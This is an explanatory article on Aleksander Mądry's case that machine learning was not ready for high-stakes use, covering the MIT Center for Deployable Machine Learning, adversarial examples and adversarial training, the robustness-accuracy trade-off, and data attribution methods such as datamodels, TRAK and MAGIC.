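# Aleksander Mądry's case for deployable machine learning and the MIT Center for Deployable Machine Learning

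## The MIT center and its claim that machine learning was not ready for use

Aleksander Mądry is a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who studies why machine learning systems fail and how to make them dependable. Around 2018 he began to argue that machine learning did well on tests but was too brittle and too poorly understood for uses such as driving a car or diagnosing disease. He led the MIT Center for Deployable Machine Learning, which brought together faculty members to make machine learning "deployable", meaning robust, reliable and understandable enough for responsible use outside the laboratory.

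Mądry came to machine learning from the theory of algorithms. A native of Wrocław, Poland, he studied physics and computer science there and earned a doctorate at MIT in 2011 for new algorithms on graphs (networks of points and links). He then spent a year at Microsoft Research New England and three years teaching at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne. He joined the MIT faculty in 2015 and turned to machine learning shortly afterwards, drawn by deep learning, in which models made of many layers of simple computing units learn from data. "It seemed to work, but no one actually understood how and why," he recalled in *Doing machine learning the right way*, a March 2020 MIT News profile. In algorithm theory, a result usually comes with a proof that covers every possible input, including the worst one, and Mądry went on to ask for something similar in machine learning.

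### What a test score measures

In supervised learning, the kind of machine learning Mądry mostly had in mind, developers start with examples that come with the right answer, such as photographs labeled "pig" or "airliner". They split these examples into a training set and a test set. An algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers agree with the labels in the training set. The developers then score the model on the test set, which played no role in training. A benchmark is a fixed test set that many research groups share so that they can compare their models. ImageNet was the standard benchmark for image recognition. *Robustness and Interpretability*, Mądry's slides for a talk at MIT in November 2018, charted the error rate on ImageNet from 2010 to 2017. The human error rate was between the results for 2014 and 2015, so by that measure machines had overtaken people.

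He titled the slide with that chart "The Big Lie of (Supervised) ML". Developers draw both the training set and the test set from one distribution, D, which describes the possible inputs and how often each occurs. The test score therefore estimates how often the model will err on new random draws from D. In use, the inputs come from a different distribution, D′. This difference is called distribution shift, and because of it a low error on D does not guarantee a low error on D′.

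In a *3Q* interview a few weeks after the symposium (Martineau, 2018), Mądry called the assumption that training data represent the real world "too optimistic" and relayed two hospital cases from his colleague David Sontag. In the first, an example of distribution shift, a major disaster limits the data available on emergency room patients, and a model that doesn't account for the change makes unreliable predictions. In the second, a skeptical radiologist found widespread errors in the diagnostic labels of a huge collection of chest X-rays released by the US National Institutes of Health. A model trained on wrong labels will make wrong diagnoses, and testing it on data with the same errors would count those diagnoses as correct.

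Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a model fail. In an example from Mądry's slides, a classifier labels a photograph of a pig "pig" with 91% confidence. When a pattern that looks like static is multiplied by 0.005 and added to the photograph, a person still sees the same pig, but the classifier labels it "airliner" with 99% confidence. An ordinary benchmark would almost never catch this, because the attacker computes the pattern to fool a model, and a random draw from the data distribution D will practically never contain it. A model's average accuracy can therefore be excellent even when many test images have near-copies that make it fail.

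Simpler changes to an image can also cause errors. In another example from the slides, a model mistook a revolver for a mousetrap after the photograph was rotated and shifted. Four MIT students, two of whom later joined Mądry's lab, challenged a published claim that such tricks would fail in the physical world because a car's camera sees an object from many angles, which cancels out the misleading information. They told MIT News, in *Why did my classifier just mistake a turtle for a rifle?*, that they thought there was no way that could be true. They 3D-printed turtles to refute it, and a classifier mistook a turtle for a rifle from most viewpoints.

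### The argument, premise by premise

Put in order, the case that Mądry and his colleagues made between 2018 and 2020 runs like this:

1. Benchmarks measure average performance on data that resemble the training data.
2. Real use brings unfamiliar inputs, and sometimes hostile ones.
3. Where the stakes are high, the worst case matters more than the average.
4. Nobody understands the models well enough to predict where they will fail.
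5. So in critical uses, reliability has to come before deployment.

The third premise concerns engineering priorities. Mądry told Martineau that researchers had until recently struggled to reach even decent average-case performance, and that now that they had largely achieved it, the worst case was the next challenge. *Reliable and Robust Machine Learning*, a project statement from MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL) last updated in February 2020, is blunter. It calls worst-case performance "the chief design goal" and states that deep neural networks "largely fail catastrophically" against it.

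The argument depends mostly on the fourth point, that engineers could not predict which inputs would break a model. If they could, they could keep those inputs away from the model or hand them to a person, and responsibly use the model for the rest. Mądry's evidence that they could not was the adversarial example. He told MIT News that people think of the models as superhuman, but that the models "didn't actually solve the classification problem we intend them to solve." On that reading, the model labeled a pig an airliner because it had learned something that correlates with pigs in the data, and nobody knew exactly what.

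The slides include three mock commandments: do not train on data you don't fully trust, because an attacker can plant harmful examples in it; do not let anyone use your model or see its outputs unless you trust them completely, because they can copy it or probe it for weaknesses; and do not fully trust its predictions. Mądry did not take these literally; the second would rule out nearly every commercial product if he had. He then asked "Are we doomed?" and answered no, provided that researchers treated attacks as stress tests and changed how they built models, for instance through adversarial training, which means training on the worst small changes to an input that one can find. He also conceded to Martineau that guarantees involve trade-offs. Neither the slides nor the interview gives a figure for how reliable a model must be before it drives a car, so the fifth premise serves more as a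 general aim than as a test of whether a model is ready.

### The center

The symposium where Mądry showed those slides, on November 20, 2018, was a forerunner of the center. He organized it with the computer vision researcher Antonio Torralba, and MIT counted about 200 participants, including some 40 graduate students who presented posters. The host was the MIT Quest for Intelligence, a campus-wide initiative that MIT launched that year to study natural and artificial intelligence together.

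No exact founding date for the MIT Center for Deployable Machine Learning is on record, but it was probably founded in the second half of 2019 or the first weeks of 2020. MIT did not include it among the collaborations described in the Quest's annual report for 2018–2019. In March 2020 MIT News wrote that Mądry and his colleagues had "recently founded" it, and MIT called it new in the 2019–2020 report. That report lists the center as one of three research affiliates of the Quest, with faculty in interpretability (the study of how models reach their answers), security, computer vision and applied machine learning. In the same report, MIT stated the center's premise bluntly, writing that most AI systems "aren't ready for prime time." The center's mission statement is more measured. It says that the "super-human" performance of the best systems has led people to expect a revolution, and it sets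 the goal of building systems "safe, robust, and reliable enough to be confidently and responsibly deployed."

MIT named no funder for the center and gave no funding figure. Figures are available for the other two affiliates in 2019–2020, with $240 million over ten years for a joint laboratory with IBM and $25 million over five years for a collaboration with the insurer Liberty Mutual. MIT also did not publish a list of the center's members. The closest substitute is MIT CSAIL's page for a graduate student affiliated with the center, which shows Mądry as lead and "+10" in place of further names. Mądry spoke publicly as the center's director, for example in July 2020 at the MIT Industrial Liaison Program's *Frontiers of AI/ML* (2020), where he traced the brittleness of models to the way they learn and the way researchers evaluate them. Another office ran that event, and there is no record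 of the center having a conference or lecture series of its own.

MIT's report for 2020–2021 still listed the center as an affiliate of the Quest, with the same leader and faculty fields. Mądry still held the title of director in March 2023, when he testified to Congress; he later worked at OpenAI. By June 2026 the center's website had only the mission statement and a "Team" heading with no names under it. MIT CSAIL's page for the center, *Center for Deployable Machine Learning (CDML)*, last updated in January 2026, has the same mission text and lists no people or events. MIT has not announced that the center has closed, but there is no sign of current activity. Mądry and his students published the research that made the argument known, so the center was probably a name for work that his lab was doing anyway.

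### The first premise on current models

The 2018 examples came from image classifiers. Mądry's group later checked whether language models, which are far more capable, had closed the gap between test scores and dependability. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) begins with how benchmarks age. Researchers introduce a benchmark when models score below 50% on it. Once scores stall at 90 or 95%, they call the benchmark "saturated", blame the remaining errors on bad labels, and move on to something harder. Nobody then has a reason to find out whether the last 5% are the benchmark's mistakes or the model's.

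To find out, the group took fifteen such benchmarks, from single-step arithmetic to reading comprehension, and cleaned a portion of each. They put every question to several leading models and inspected by hand any question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong labels and threw out questions that were ambiguous or contradictory. On the cleaned sets, which they call "platinum" benchmarks, a perfect score is possible and every error is the model's own. (The method can miss a flawed question on which all the models happen to agree with the flawed answer.)

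The field was partly right to attribute the models' apparent errors to bad questions or labels. These accounted for 77% of the apparent errors on SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, 48% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and only 10% on a set of pronoun puzzles. The rest were real mistakes by the models. Most of them, for example, failed a puzzle in which someone stirs coffee with a pen and "it" gets full of ink, and the model had to say whether "it" was the pen or the coffee. The best model of January 2025, OpenAI's o1 at its highest effort setting, had an average error rate of 0.75%, and the weakest of the 24 entries had 11%. Almost every model made mistakes on almost every set apart from the simplest arithmetic.

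Those models are now long out of date. In a newer test from Google, *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) asked 18 current models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, and 100% when they had several tries and needed only one success. When a family counted only if the model answered all four variants correctly and consistently across repeated runs, the average for those five fell to 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. The top score belongs to a model from OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra, rather than one of Google's own, according to Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*.

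The result is less dramatic than it looks for two reasons. First, part of the drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right with probability *p* on each independent try is right *n* times in a row with probability *pⁿ*. For *p* = 0.97, the probability of four right answers in a row is 88.5%. Second, Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had failed it at least once in four tries, and only if a failure would look absurd. Selecting questions this way is good for finding weak spots but gives a poor estimate of how often a chatbot goes wrong in ordinary use. Failures of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. According to Rojas (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, these were mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects.

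Still, a model that works unsupervised and gets each step right 97% of the time is more likely to fail than succeed at a 23-step task, unless something catches its errors along the way. So the first premise holds up, in a narrower form than Mądry gave it. The models were inconsistent on easy, ordinary questions even when nobody was attacking them, and high average scores concealed this. But both studies are themselves benchmarks. The fault lies in which questions researchers keep and how they count the results, and they can fix both.

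### Useful without being reliable everywhere

One can accept all of these numbers and still reject the conclusion, because people safely use plenty of unreliable things by keeping them to jobs they do well or by checking the results. Vendrow and colleagues provide some evidence for this view. In their tests, o1 made no errors on ten of the fifteen sets, more capable models were generally more reliable, and different models were strongest on different tasks, so a careful user could choose the right one for each job. They also set adversarial examples aside because these generally do not resemble the odd cases a model meets in real use, unless the users themselves are attacking it. This position, from Mądry's own group, considerably weakens the half of the second premise that concerns hostile inputs, at least for systems that no one is trying to break.

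Checking can even make a model useful when most of its attempts fail. Kelly and colleagues open their paper with AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Proof-checking software rejects every wrong attempt, so a model that fails 99 times and succeeds once has still produced a proof. Only the best attempt matters in such work, so ordinary capability benchmarks measure the right thing.

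This reply works only if the user knows where the model is reliable or has a check that takes little effort and finishes in time. The first condition is hard to meet. Vendrow and colleagues found that one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given school problems that involve division, would sometimes round up an answer that was already a whole number. It did so more often when the answer had few divisors, and about 20% of the time when the answer was prime. A company that had restricted the model to simple sums would still have run into this error, because no one would have thought to exclude problems with prime answers. The second condition depends on the use. A mathematician can wait for proof software to finish checking a result, but a passenger in a self-driving car can't wait for a check, and Mądry made his argument about cases like the passenger's.

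## Robustness: holding up against the worst case

When nobody can check a model's answer in time, the model itself has to withstand bad inputs. Mądry's group began with small changes chosen by an attacker, the version of this requirement that is easiest to state exactly. A classifier is robust on an image if it gives the right label for that image and for every altered copy within a stated limit. Usually, the limit is that no brightness value in any pixel may change by more than ε (epsilon). For color photographs, whose values run from 0 to 255, researchers often set ε to 8, a change people barely notice.

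Robust accuracy is the share of test images on which the classifier meets this condition, and clean accuracy is its accuracy on unaltered images. Nobody can try every altered copy, so researchers run the strongest attacks they have and count the images that the model still gets right. The result is an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack might fool the model on more images.

### Training on the worst case

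Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned this requirement into a training goal:

> min over *θ* of E [ max over *δ* in *S* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

- *θ* stands for the model's internal numbers.
- *x* is an image and *y* its correct label, both drawn from the data distribution D.
- *δ* is the change to the image, with one number per pixel value.
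- *S* is the set of changes the attacker may make, here all those that move no value by more than ε.
- *L* is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse.
- E is the average over D.

The inner "max" represents the attacker, who looks for the allowed change that does the most harm. The outer "min" represents the developer, who looks for the model on which that worst change does the least harm on average. Ordinary training uses the same formula without the "max". If a developer could bring the expression close to zero, almost no allowed change would fool the model, including ones nobody had thought of yet. Earlier defenses targeted particular attacks and came with no such guarantee.

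Adversarial training works on both problems in turn:

1. Take a batch of training images and add a random change within the limit to each.
2. Compute how the loss would respond to a slight change in each pixel (the gradient), and move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If a pixel has gone past the limit, move it back to the edge.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, the group took seven steps of size 2, with ε at 8.
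5. Adjust *θ* to lower the loss on the altered images, keeping their correct labels, and start on the next batch.

The attack in steps 1 to 4 is called projected gradient descent, or PGD. The loss has many separate peaks within the limit, and PGD climbs only one of them, so it could easily get stuck on a low one. To see how much this mattered, the group restarted PGD 100,000 times from random points around each of several images. The peaks it reached were far apart but almost equally high. The group took this as evidence that no gradient-based attack would do much better. This is a pattern seen in experiments, not a proof, so the guarantee depends on the strength of the attack used in training.

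Robustness depended on both the strength of the attack used in training and the size of the network. When attacks could make larger changes to an image, networks trained on a one-step attack, which takes less computation than PGD, withstood that attack but had no resistance to PGD. Small networks trained against PGD gave the same answer for every image.

### The results in 2017 and now

The method worked well on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. An ordinary network's accuracy fell from 99.2% to 6.4% under the one-step attack, while the adversarially trained network was still 89.3% accurate under the strongest attack in the group's tests. On CIFAR-10 the method achieved only 45.8%, which the group called "still far from satisfactory".

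The best overview of newer models is *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which analyzes 186 robust models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every entry with the same four attacks. RobustBench has no MNIST ranking, and its newest model dates from 2024. The table shows the 2017 results alongside the most robust model in each of three rankings.

| Year of model | Test set | Limit ε | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
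|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | MNIST | 0.3 (on a scale of 0 to 1) | 98.8% | 89.3% |
| 2017 | CIFAR-10 | 8 of 255 | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| 2024 | CIFAR-10 | 8 of 255 | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| 2024 | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8 of 255 | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| 2024 | ImageNet | 4 of 255 | 78.8% | 62.1% |

Seven years of work raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 30 percentage points. That is real progress, but the most robust model still fails on a quarter of the images, even though the task has only ten classes and people can barely see the changes. With 100 classes, the failure rate is more than half.

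### Why robustness can cost accuracy

Robust models also do worse on ordinary images. In Bunzel's comparison, the best ordinary CIFAR-10 model scores 99.5% and the most robust one scores 93.6%, so the robust model makes about thirteen times as many mistakes when nobody is attacking. Part of that gap comes from differences in network design, but robust models still trailed ordinary models of the same design by an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

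*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), a paper from Mądry's group, constructs a simple case where this is unavoidable rather than a flaw in the training method. The label *y* is +1 or −1. One reliable feature of the input equals the label with probability *p*, say 95%. The other *d* features are weak. Each is a random number from a bell curve with a spread of 1, centered at +η when the label is +1 and at −η when it is −1, where η is very small.

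Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But averaging all 10,000 cancels the noise, and the sign of the average matches the label 99.9% of the time. A developer who cares only about clean accuracy should use the average and ignore the reliable feature.

An attacker who can shift every feature by up to 0.06, twice η, hardly affects the reliable feature, which is always +1 or −1. But the shift can move the center of each weak feature from +0.03 to −0.03 (when the label is +1), and their average is then wrong 99.9% of the time.

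Tsipras and colleagues proved a limit for every possible classifier on this task. If its clean error rate is at most *e*, its robust accuracy is at most *e* × *p*/(1 − *p*), which is 19*e* when *p* is 95%. For example, in about 50 of every 1,000 inputs, the reliable feature is wrong and the weak features contradict it. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can make only 10 mistakes, so it can follow the reliable feature in at most 10 of those 50 conflicts, or 20%. The attack creates the same kind of conflict in the other 950 inputs, where the reliable feature is right. The classifier still follows it at most 20% of the time, which gives at most 190 correct answers out of 1,000, or 19%. At 96% clean accuracy, the limit is 76%. A classifier that uses only the reliable feature gets 95% with or without the attack, so in this example, lowering clean accuracy from 99% to 95% raises robust accuracy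 from at most 19% to 95%.

More training data would not help, because the conflict is in the distribution itself. But in the example, no classifier is both robust and nearly perfect, and nobody knows whether that is true of photographs. Human vision suggests that such a classifier might exist for them, although Tsipras and colleagues note that people score below models on some benchmarks. They also found that adversarial training can improve clean accuracy when training data are scarce, especially on MNIST. Bunzel's figures show that the loss of accuracy has persisted, which could mean that the trade-off is inherent or just that training methods are not good enough yet.

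### Real patterns that people do not see

The weak features in the toy example are useful, but a tiny change reverses them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, another paper from Mądry's group, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that real images are full of such patterns, which they called non-robust features. They defined a feature as a function *f* that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of zero and a spread of one. A feature is useful if the average of *y* × *f*(*x*) is positive, meaning that it tends to agree with the label. It is robust if that average is still not negative after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each image. In the toy example, the attack lowers the reliable feature's average from 0.90 to 0.84 and each weak feature's from 0.03 to −0.03.

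To test whether real image sets contain non-robust features, the group built a training set that looks mislabeled:

1. They took an ordinary training image, say of a dog, and picked another class as a target, say "frog".
2. They used an attack to make a tiny change to the image, so that an ordinary network classified it as a frog. A person would still see a dog.
3. They labeled the altered image "frog" and did the same for the rest of the training set.
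4. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on normal images with correct labels.

When they picked the targets at random, the new network got 63.3% of normal CIFAR-10 test images right, compared with 95.3% for an ordinary network and 10% for guessing. When they instead used a fixed rule, under which every dog, for example, was labeled "frog", the new network got 43.7% right.

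The 43.7% result is lower but provides stronger evidence. In that training set, the features a person can see are paired with the wrong labels, so a network that learned from ears and tails would call a normal dog a frog. Only the tiny changes connected the images to their new labels. If those changes had exploited meaningless quirks of the first network, the second could not have learned from them how to recognize real frogs. The changes must therefore have contained patterns that real frogs have and people do not notice. This would also explain why an adversarial example made for one model often works on another, because both have learned the same patterns. The result also supports Mądry's earlier suspicion that models had learned something other than what people intended.

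### The objection that some adversarial examples are just bugs

The online journal *Distill* invited other researchers to test these findings. Two of them, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were skeptical at first, but both reproduced the mislabeled-image result, and nobody in the exchange reported a failed replication, according to *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019).

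Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, weakened the random-target result. Pushing an image toward "frog" can also add faint robust features. A simple model trained on only the robust features of the random-target images reached 23.5% accuracy on normal images, so non-robust features don't account for all of the 63.3%. On the fixed-rule images, the same model got 6.8%, worse than guessing, and Goh concluded that this version gave stronger evidence.

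The most serious objection came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He designed an attack that made one network fail while ten similar networks still answered correctly. It worked on its target 98.6% of the time. On a newly trained network it worked 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD. He then repeated the fixed-rule experiment, and a network trained on his own altered images got 2.5% of normal images right, compared with 23.7% when he used PGD. These adversarial examples exploited faults in one particular network and contained nothing worth learning.

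He also showed that such faults can arise without non-robust features. The task was to tell almost entirely black images from almost entirely white ones, with 10% of the training labels wrong. A simple classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 per pixel, but a large network that had memorized the wrong labels failed under changes of 0.01.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they had never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They argued that some do, so fixing the bugs in models will not solve the problem. They added that Nakkiran's examples fit their account of why attacks carry over between models, since his did not carry over and a new network learned nothing from them.

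The reply is sound, but its claim is narrower than the paper's title, and it doesn't establish how much of the problem each cause accounts for. The proportions matter in practice because removing bugs should not reduce accuracy, whereas a model that stops using real patterns loses information. The evidence shows that both causes exist and that the standard attack mostly finds the useful patterns.

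### How common attacks must be before robustness pays

Even if robustness is achievable, most companies may not need it. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that attacks on most business systems are unlikely and that other design choices often handle the risk better. For instance, cryptographic signatures can reveal tampering with training data. A model that only staff can use is a less likely target than one that screens strangers' transactions for fraud.

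For attacks that alter the input, they calculate when a robust model is worth using. Let *A* be the ordinary model's accuracy, *q* the share of inputs that are attacks, and *z* the accuracy lost by making the model robust. Assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, that the robust model is as accurate under attack as otherwise, and that all errors are equally harmful. The robust model is worth using only if *z* is less than *A* × *q*. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model must be more than 94.05% accurate.

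Today's robust models are not nearly that close. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 model is 99.5% accurate, while the most robust one is 93.6% accurate, or 75.3% under attack. If we again assume that every attack on the ordinary model works, the robust model makes fewer errors overall only when more than about 7% of all inputs are attacks, and few systems face nearly that many. Raff and colleagues also estimate that robust training takes 100 to more than 1,000 times the usual amount of computation.

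The answer depends on how much harm a successful attack does compared with an ordinary mistake. If it does 100 times as much, the same two models break even when about one input in 1,300 is an attack. Raff and colleagues accept this. In their loan example, an honest customer may return money paid by mistake, but a criminal will have moved it abroad. They recommend robust models where attacks are realistic and unusually harmful. The attack rate can also rise, because an attacker who finds a method that works will use it again.

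This objection limits the program more than it refutes it, since Mądry's argument was about critical uses from the start. But Raff and colleagues write that models trained for the worst case do not commonly cope better with ordinary surprises, which removes one reason to train every model this way.

### Nobody can write down every change

Mądry later raised a different objection himself. On September 7, 2023, he gave the AI keynote at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Standards and Performance Metrics for On-Road Automated Vehicles Workshop*. In his slides, *Robust ML*, he credited the field with "a lot of progress" on adversarial robustness, then asked whether this was the right approach at all. He argued that the overarching challenge was the "lack of proper specification", or underspecification.

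The difficulty is that someone has to choose the set *S* of allowed changes in the min-max formula, and the guarantee covers nothing outside it. In 2017 the group's MNIST network held up against changes of up to 0.3, the limit used in training, but its accuracy dropped sharply when the changes were slightly larger. Limits on pixel changes also leave out most of the variation that a camera on a road records. Mądry's slides list weather, the time of day and, for a picture of a ship, the color of the hull and the flag. One can add each of these to *S*, but the list has no obvious end.

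He saw the same problem in training data. In one of his examples, the share of hat pictures that show a cat rises from 50% to 60%. Someone may have planted those pictures to manipulate the model, or cats in hats may have become more popular. The numbers are the same either way, so a developer must decide what the data should look like before specifying which changes a model should resist.

Mądry added that having to specify all this "goes against what we need ML for". The slide doesn't elaborate, but his reasoning is presumably that people train a model to recognize planes because they cannot write down what makes something look like a plane. Someone who could list every change that leaves a plane a plane would already have written down much of what the model was supposed to learn.

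The group had anticipated part of this. The 2017 paper called for broader notions of similarity between images, and Tsipras and colleagues wrote that the right set of changes depends on the use. By 2023 Mądry doubted that anyone could list every such change. A partial list is still useful. A car's camera system should at least not fail because of noise that a driver can't see, and the best models don't yet meet even that requirement. Meeting it, however, would protect a model only against that kind of noise.

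Mądry kept a smaller role for adversarial training, as a way to make models ignore what people ignore. Tsipras and colleagues had found that the pixels that most affect a robust model's answer make more sense to people than the pixels that most affect an ordinary model's. For the larger problem, he preferred to monitor systems rather than certify them. He ended his talk by arguing that making machine learning robust requires people to understand and control how the training data shape a model's decisions.

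## Data attribution: tracing a prediction to its training examples

When people cannot fully specify what a model should do, the training examples are the main thing they can still control. Mądry therefore wanted tools that show which examples affect a given decision. In an example from his 2023 slides, a model labels a photograph "dog" with 85% confidence, and the task is to find the training images that most affected that prediction.

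Data attribution estimates how a model's output would have changed if the developers had left certain examples out of the training data. Searching for similar examples doesn't measure this. A training image can look almost exactly like the test image and still make no difference to the output, because the model can learn the same thing from hundreds of other images.

Attribution also differs from explaining a model's internal workings, an approach Mądry had doubts about. He warned that models often "reason" so differently from people that a correct explanation may be incomprehensible, and that explanations may reflect what makes sense to us instead of what the model does. An attribution can be wrong too, but researchers can check it directly by removing the examples, retraining the model and looking at its answer.

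### Datamodels

The most obvious method is to retrain a model many times on different parts of the data. Mądry's group did this for image classifiers, as Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) describe in *Datamodels*:

1. Choose one test image.
2. Draw a random subset of the training set, for example half of it, and train a new model on that subset.
3. Record the new model's margin on the test image, which is its score for the correct class minus its highest score for any wrong class. A positive margin means a correct answer.
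4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.
5. Fit a simple function that predicts the margin from the list of training examples that were present.

That function is the datamodel. It ignores what the training images look like and just adds up one weight for each image in the subset *S′*:

> g(*S′*) = θ₀ + sum of θⱼ over every example *j* in *S′*

The group chose the weights to make this expression as small as possible, where f(*Sᵢ*) is the margin actually recorded for subset *Sᵢ*:

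> average over all subsets *Sᵢ* of (g(*Sᵢ*) − f(*Sᵢ*))² + λ × sum of |θⱼ|

The first part penalizes wrong predictions. The second, scaled by λ, penalizes large weights and pushes most of them to exactly zero, because a given prediction probably depends on few training images.

Here is an invented example with four training images. A and B show cats, C shows a dog and D shows a truck. The test image is a cat, and five training runs give these margins:

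| Images in the training subset | Margin on the test image |
|---|---|
| A | 1.5 |
| A, B | 2.5 |
| A, C | 0.5 |
| A, D | 1.5 |
| B, C | −0.5 |

Adding B to A raises the margin by 1, adding C lowers it by 1, and adding D changes nothing. The weights that fit all five runs are +2 for A, +1 for B, −1 for C and 0 for D, with θ₀ at −0.5. For a model trained on all four images, the datamodel predicts a margin of 1.5. If A is removed from the training set, it predicts −0.5, which means the model would misclassify the cat. If only B is removed, it predicts 0.5, so the model would still recognize the cat.

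Five runs are enough in this example because the invented numbers contain no noise. Real training is noisy, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 small networks for their main CIFAR-10 experiment, each on a random half of the data. This takes about a week on a machine with eight graphics processors. They trained about four million networks across all their experiments.

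To test the resulting sums, the group drew new subsets, trained 100 networks on each and averaged the margins. The correlation between predicted and actual margins was above 0.99. Part of that agreement probably arises because some test images are easier than others whatever the training set. But the datamodels also predicted the effect of removing particular sets of 10 to 1,280 training images, with a correlation of 0.96.

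They also showed that a correct answer can depend on a small number of training examples, which an ordinary test score does not reveal. For half of the CIFAR-10 test images, removing fewer than 200 well-chosen training images (0.4% of the total) made newly trained networks misclassify the test image. Mislabeling 35 chosen training images had the same effect.

### TRAK and the linear datamodeling score

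Each of those networks took 17 seconds to train. Nobody can train a large model hundreds of thousands of times, so Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, replaced most of the retraining with a calculation. It has five steps:

1. Take a trained model and treat its output as a linear function of its internal numbers, which is roughly right for small changes. Each example then becomes a gradient, a list of how strongly the output on that example responds to each internal number.
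2. Shorten these lists, which can have billions of entries, to a few thousand numbers by multiplying them by a random matrix. A mathematical result from 1984 guarantees that this very probably preserves the relations between them.
3. Apply a formula for the effect of leaving out one example. Statisticians have long had one for logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier, and the first two steps have turned the network into roughly that.
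4. Do the same for several models, each trained on a random part of the data, and average the results to smooth out chance differences between them.
5. Set the smallest scores to zero.

The group defined the linear datamodeling score (LDS) to compare attribution methods. Researchers train models on many random subsets of the data and record each model's output on one test input. They then predict the output for each subset by adding up the method's scores for the examples in it. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and recorded outputs, averaged over many test inputs. It is 1 if the method ranks the subsets in the right order and about 0 if its scores are random.

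On CIFAR-10, TRAK reached an LDS of 0.355 with 100 separately trained models, and 0.329 with only five training runs by using snapshots from different stages of each. Park and colleagues found that it could match datamodels with a hundredth of the computation or less. Still, an LDS of 0.355 is a weak correlation. It can help find groups of training images worth inspecting, but it is too weak to say with confidence how removing a given group would change one prediction.

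### Working backward through one training run

Part of the remaining error comes from randomness in training rather than flaws in the method. Two models trained on the same data can behave differently because they started from different random weights or saw the examples in a different order, and the data can't explain that difference. Datamodels and TRAK therefore estimate how a training procedure behaves on average, whereas someone investigating a failure usually wants to know about the model that failed.

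In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) changed the question to fit this case. They fixed every source of randomness so that only the data could change the result. They gave each training example a weight of 1, so that setting the weight to 0 removes the example. They then computed the metagradient, which measures how the trained model's output would respond to a slight change in each of these weights. To predict the effect of removing a group of examples, they added up the group's entries in the metagradient and reversed the sign.

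Computing a metagradient means going backward through every step of training, and saving the model's state at every step takes too much storage. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, including Mądry, solved this in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) by saving a few states and rerunning short stretches of training to recover the others. They also found that ordinary training often gives infinite or useless metagradients, because tiny changes in the data have erratic effects. Adjustments such as wider networks made training smooth enough to fix this, but slightly reduced accuracy.

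When Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, their method had an LDS of 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for earlier methods, including TRAK. They also tested it on the data used to fine-tune Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters. Fine-tuning is a last stage of training on a smaller set of examples. Their method scored 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing. The scores fell when they removed more data, up to 20%, because the method assumes that effects grow in proportion to the change in the training data.

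This accuracy requires a lot of computation. Each prediction needs its own backward pass, which takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, so tracing 1,000 answers would take as much as several thousand training runs. In a later paper, *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), including Ilyas, reduce the number of passes. They use each pass to measure the data's influence on a weighted mix of many predictions, then estimate the separate influences from several such mixes. With 100 passes for 500 predictions, they reached an LDS of 0.45 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.91 for the full 500 passes. On a small language model, the figures were 0.55 and nearly 1. A fifth of the passes gives about half of the accuracy, which looks better than TRAK's result but is still far below the full method.

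### What works for language models

Attribution for language models works best on fine-tuning, as with Gemma-2B, or on a short stretch of training. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), who had no part in developing the method, tested it in *MathaMAGICal* on small language models that they trained from scratch on web text and arithmetic. The models had to learn to add and then multiply after seeing only the reverse order. Over a full run of 30,518 steps, the running metagradient grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step, which multiplied its starting value by at least 10⁵². Nearly 45% of the scores became too large for the computer to represent. Capping the growth prevented this, but the LDS was still only about 0.2.

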